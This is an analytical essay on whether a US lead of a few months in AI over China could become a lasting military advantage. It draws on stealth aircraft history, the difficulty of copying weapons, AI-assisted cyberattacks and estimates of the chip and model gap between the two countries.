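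Disabling a rival's forces would be much harder. The attacker would have to get into many separate military networks, some of them not connected to the internet, while trained people were looking for intruders. It would then have to disable weapons at about the same time and keep them disabled for long enough to matter. The British test measured none of this. The attacker would also struggle to know whether the attack had worked, because from a distance a disabled radar looks much like one its crew has switched off. In 1991 planners often could not tell what they had done even to buildings they had bombed and photographed.

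Real attacks have changed more slowly than test results. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States and Britain, warned that AI would transform cyber operations and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". By September software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but attacks had not risen to match (Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September and said that none of the weaknesses the attackers had exploited was new (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

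Defenders can also use AI. The Linux project, whose software runs many of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). But Dave Chismon, a senior official at the British centre, argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. Armed forces may find it especially hard to keep up, because a fix protects a ship only after somebody installs it. Other captains might delay a security fix for the same understandable reasons that the captain in 2024 had for putting off an AI update.

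## Would an AI lead last long enough to be turned into forces?

An AI lead of a few months could survive a build-up of many years if the rival took just as long to build its own forces. The leader's military advantage would start later but last just as long. But American AI companies are probably only three to seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and over a long build-up China could make up that time by running its weapons programmes slightly better.

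### The length of the advantage

Suppose the leader needs *C* years to field a capability. If a rival gains the same knowledge *L* years later and needs *R* years to field the capability, the leader has it alone for *L* + *R* − *C* years. When *C* and *R* are equal, that period is *L* years, whether fielding takes five years or ten.

The rival cancels the lead if its build-up is *L* years shorter than the leader's. The table shows how much shorter it must be when the lead is seven months. The last row uses a Pentagon target of integrating commercial AI models within 30 days of release, which Captain Kyle Dotterrer of the Army Cyber Institute describes in a Modern War Institute article.

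| Capability | Leader's fielding time | Cut that lets the rival cancel a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Major American weapon today | 12 years | 5 percent |
| F-117 | 9 years | 6.5 percent |
| LUCAS attack drone | About 1 year | 58 percent |
| Commercial AI model, if the Pentagon meets its target | 30 days | Impossible, because the lead is longer than the fielding time |

Two countries' procurement systems can easily differ in speed by 5 percent, which amounts to months on a submarine program. An AI lead of months is therefore a poor guide to which country will field the next submarine first, but it matters much more for software and cheap drones.

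### How long did the lead in stealth last?

The F-117, a US stealth aircraft, entered service in 1983. China commissioned its first stealth fighter, the J-20, in the autumn of 2017, according to *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019), though DARPA gives the year as 2018. The United States therefore had stealth aircraft 34 or 35 years before China did.

Very little of that gap came from a research lead. A Soviet physicist published the key theory first, and Westwick finds that the Soviets knew about the American programme by 1975, largely from trade magazines such as *Aviation Week*. If *L* was one year and *C* was nine years, as it was for the F-117, a gap of 34 years implies that *R* was 42 years. For much of that time nobody was trying to build a rival aircraft. China started work on its stealth fighter only in the late 1990s, and Brow argues that the Soviet Union had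 the science and industry for stealth but preferred to spend its money on air defence.

Brow's evidence for Soviet capacity is weak. It is an index of soldiers, military spending, steel, energy use and population, and the Soviet Union scored slightly above the United States on it throughout the 1980s. The index leaves out electronics, where the Soviets were furthest behind. China had passed the United States on the same index by 2007, ten years before it commissioned the J-20.

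The 34-year figure also compares a slow bomber with a fighter. The J-20's closest American equivalent is the F-22, which entered service in 2005, so by that comparison the lead was 12 years. Each fighter took about 20 years from the start of its programme to enter service, so *C* and *R* were roughly equal, and nearly all of the 12 years came from China's later start.

The advantage in combat may have ended before any rival had a comparable aircraft. Brow dates the end of the general American advantage to 2002 and attributes it to new Russian and Chinese defences. He chose that year because a Washington think tank published its first public papers on such defences then, but those papers are better evidence of American worry than of what the defences could do. The advantage lasted longer against weaker countries. CNAS (2019), a Washington research centre, estimates that the United States kept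 a decisive conventional advantage over regional opponents for more than two decades after the Cold War.

A determined rival can catch up much faster, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb. The American monopoly lasted only from 1945 to 1949. According to Brow, Stalin decided before Japan formally surrendered that the Soviet Union must have the bomb, and Soviet spies had worked inside the American project.

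### Why modern weapons are hard to copy

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, two specialists in military technology, argue that weapons have become much harder to copy because they are so complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 Phantom of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million. Every added part can interfere with others, and small faults can be fatal. Even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter, according to The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019).

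Engineers and machinists learn much of the knowledge needed to avoid such faults by trial and error, and it is not in any blueprint. Each of them knows only a small part. About 50 engineers designed the F-117, while more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so a spy or defector can now pass on only a fraction of what a rival needs. Even the original makers can lose this knowledge. The United States spent about ten years and more than $90 million relearning how to make one material for its nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and almost all the experts had left.

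Gilli and Gilli test the argument on two rising powers. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building warships but matched the design in three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent of German shells hit their targets.

China had far more help in copying American stealth fighters and did worse. Its hackers took about 50 terabytes of data in 2007, 2009 and 2011, including stealth fighter designs, and it obtained the F-117 that Serbia shot down. It also spent about $22 billion on combat aircraft engines between 2010 and 2015. One of the new engines exploded in a ground test in 2015, and three years later the engineers reportedly still did not know why. The J-20 entered service with older, weaker engines. Gilli and Gilli estimate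 that copying saved China only 14 to 20 percent of the price of an F-22, although the prices they quote imply 16 to 30 percent.

Other scholars expected copying to be easier. Michael Horowitz had warned that military technology might become increasingly "lootable" as it drew more on commercial products. Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) debated the article in *Correspondence*, published in the same journal. In an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*, Mauro Gilli said political scientists most often objected that a country with enough political will finds a way. He answered that China had worked on this type of engine since the 1980s, and that money could not replace the experience it lacked.

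China's low starting point is a bigger problem for the theory. In the late 1990s, without foreign help, its factories could build only Soviet aircraft designs from the 1950s and 1960s. The J-20's slow progress may therefore be due as much to how far behind the whole industry was as to how hard stealth is to copy. The evidence also stops in early 2019, when the J-20 had been in service for less than two years.

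The theory doesn't fit cheap weapons well. In the same interview, Mauro Gilli said that the debate on drone warfare had "almost completely faded away", partly because reliable drones were harder to build and use than people had assumed. The war in Ukraine has since revived the debate, and LUCAS, the American copy of an Iranian drone, reached combat quickly.

### How the Soviet Union and China responded

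In the 1970s Soviet theorists combined stealth and guided weapons in a concept they called the "reconnaissance-strike complex". According to Westwick, American analysts studied the Soviet reaction and discussed its implications in a new series of workshops from 1982.

Marshal Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet general staff, warned publicly in 1984 that new conventional weapons were becoming almost as effective as nuclear ones. He lost his post that September. The Soviet Union continued to spend heavily on air defence. Caspar Weinberger, the American Secretary of Defense, said in 1987 that America's ability to enter Soviet airspace had forced the Soviets to spend the equivalent of more than $120 billion defending it. He had an interest in showing that American bombers were good value, and most of that spending was a response to ordinary bombers.

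The Gulf War had a greater effect on China. Chinese officers had thought of air power mainly as a way to defend their own territory, but according to a history of air power that Brow cites, the war "shattered" this view. In 1993 China's leaders changed their military strategy to prepare for regional wars fought with advanced technology. China's annual military spending rose from $23 billion in 1991 to $228 billion in 2017, by Gilli and Gilli's figures.

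China's planners looked for weapons that would let a weaker side defeat a stronger one, especially long-range missiles and layered air defences, rather than trying to match the American force system by system. Malkasian reports that by the mid-2010s, before the J-20 entered service, most observers judged the Chinese and Russian systems good enough to thwart an air campaign like that of 1991.

The leader's advantage can therefore end before the rival has copied anything. If the rival can field a good countermeasure in *K* years, where *K* is less than *R*, the advantage lasts only *L* + *K* − *C* years. A countermeasure may also be much cheaper than the weapon it is meant to defeat. Gady noted that a long-range anti-ship missile costs at most a little over $1 million, while the newest American aircraft carrier costs more than $13 billion. Mauro Gilli replied that China was still building carriers,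 fighters and submarines, so it evidently did not think missiles were enough.

### What a rival can do while the leader builds

A long build-up gives the rival time to prepare, if it knows what is coming. The Soviets heard of stealth eight years before the F-117 entered service, but secrecy made that time less useful to them. Alan Brown, a Lockheed engineer whom Brow quotes, said that secrecy also kept an adversary from learning that "a problem has been solved". Published estimates of the B-2 bomber's radar cross section ranged from five square metres to a millionth of a square metre, so Soviet analysts could hardly tell what their radars would have to detect.

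Espionage would probably help a rival more with AI than it did with aircraft. China could not build an F-22 from stolen files because it lacked the experience and the engines. A trained AI model is itself a file, and a thief with suitable chips can run it at once. Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, or training a new model on its answers. A stolen model would shorten *L*, but the thief would still have to build any weapons it designed.

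Allies can shorten *R*. In the 1980s Israel gave China know-how in radar and fire control, and after the Cold War Russia licensed China to build a modern fighter. A country afraid of falling behind in AI might seek similar help, or pool its research with other countries that share its fear.

The rival could also attack first. It would have the most reason to do so shortly before the leader's new weapons arrive, since its chances would be worse afterwards. Iraq let the coalition gather its forces undisturbed, but a stronger country might not. A nuclear power could instead threaten war unless the leader agreed to stop or to share its technology.

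### The gap between American and Chinese AI

Estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models about three to seven months behind the best American ones. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, reports a gap of three to six months for China's openly released models and cites an estimate of about seven months from the research group Epoch AI. These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. Carlos Perez, a security specialist, told the site that China also has unreleased models. American companies hold some back too, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

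The Cipher Brief calls such a lead "effectively meaningless" for military purposes because armed forces take years to absorb AI. That follows only if China absorbs it faster, since the leader would still finish first if both sides were equally slow. The article argues that China can put its technology companies to work for its military immediately, while the United States has to pass a law first. Dotterrer cites an analyst who likewise thinks China's institutions are designed to move commercial technology quickly into military use. Neither article gives measured fielding times, and in the one case where both countries' times are known, China's J-20 took as long as the American F-22.

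Ideas in AI spread quickly. After the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, outside developers produced improved versions within weeks. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first model trained to reason at length before answering, but did not publish the full training method. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Dotterrer reports in the Modern War Institute article that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, trail the best models by about three months.

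Computing power is harder to copy. According to Dotterrer, the United States has more than 4,000 data centres to China's roughly 400, and its largest cloud companies spend about five times as much as their Chinese counterparts. Data centres differ so much in size that their number is a poor measure, and spending is probably the better guide.

Dotterrer estimates that AI algorithms improve about threefold a year, so the same result takes a third of the computing power a year later. At that rate, if the spending gap left Chinese developers with a fifth of American computing power, they would need about 18 months to match a given American model. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, they would need about 11 months. The actual gap is smaller than either figure, so Chinese developers must be making up some of the difference, perhaps by concentrating their chips on fewer projects or by distilling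 American models.

Export policy could narrow the gap in chips. In December 2025 the White House allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, which Dotterrer thinks significantly erodes the American advantage. But according to the Cipher Brief, none had arrived by mid-2026 because the Chinese government was steering its companies towards domestic suppliers. China also has more than twice as much electricity generating capacity as the United States, which will matter more as data centres grow.

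### Could the lead widen?

The examples of fast copying come from years when people still did most AI research. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo expect the leader's advantage to grow once AI does most of the research.

Faster research does not by itself make the lead longer. Suppose AI ability, on some measure, doubles every six months and China follows the same path seven months behind. American systems would be about 2.2 times as capable as Chinese ones. If AI researchers cut the doubling time to one month and China still followed seven months behind, American systems would be 128 times as capable, but the lead would still be seven months. New weapons based on that research might be far better than China's, but the United States would not have them to itself any longer than before.

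The lead grows only if the leader gets through the same research faster than the rival later does. *AI 2027* has the American company doing research at 25 times the ordinary speed and the Chinese one at ten times. Each month the leader gains 15 months of ordinary progress on its rival, which the rival would need a month and a half to cover at its tenfold speed. Six months at these speeds would add nine months to the lead.

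Chips are one reason to expect such a difference. AI systems that do research run on chips, so a country with five times as many chips could run roughly five times as many of these systems, although they would not necessarily make progress five times as fast. The leading companies could also stop publishing their methods and keep their best models for internal use. DeepSeek caught up without OpenAI's full training method, but it could study the released model, and it would have had much more trouble copying a model it never saw.

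Chip factories are also more like Gilli and Gilli's jet engines than like algorithms, because making chips and engines takes skills that workers and companies acquire over many years. This would help the United States keep a lead in computing power even if every new idea leaked within weeks, which could lengthen *L*. But the factories that turn designs into drones and missiles are also hard to copy, and China has more of them, which could shorten *R*.

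### Designs that are old on arrival

Engineers have to settle a weapon's design before factories can make it in quantity. The F-117's basic design was about five years old when the aircraft entered service. This gap did little harm because the technology was advancing slowly. If research had been running at ten times the ordinary speed, the design would have been out of date by the equivalent of 50 years of ordinary progress.

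This can help the side that starts later. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead, research in both countries runs at ten times the ordinary speed, and American engineers freeze a design today. Chinese engineers wait a year before freezing theirs. By then they know what the Americans will know five months from now, so their design benefits from about four more years of research at the ordinary speed. If both countries take equally long to build, the American weapon arrives a year before a better Chinese one.

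The leader could respond by starting a new version every few months, but its factories would then make fewer of each, and its troops would have to keep learning new equipment. If it waited instead, it would have nothing new in the meantime. Britain faced a similar problem in 1906, when its new battleship *Dreadnought* made its large fleet of older battleships obsolete along with everyone else's. This gave Germany a chance to compete.

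Software updates can keep some weapons current after delivery. A drone might receive a better target-recognition model every month, but its computer, sensors and battery still date from the year engineers froze the design. Dotterrer warns that a model that performs well in a data centre is useless to troops if it cannot run on the hardware they have.

How much a design's age matters depends on the enemy. Lockheed had settled the F-117's basic shape in the 1970s, and it was good enough to attack central Baghdad in 1991. Iraq had not spent those years in an arms race with the United States, but a rival seven months behind in AI would be improving its own designs and defences throughout the build-up.
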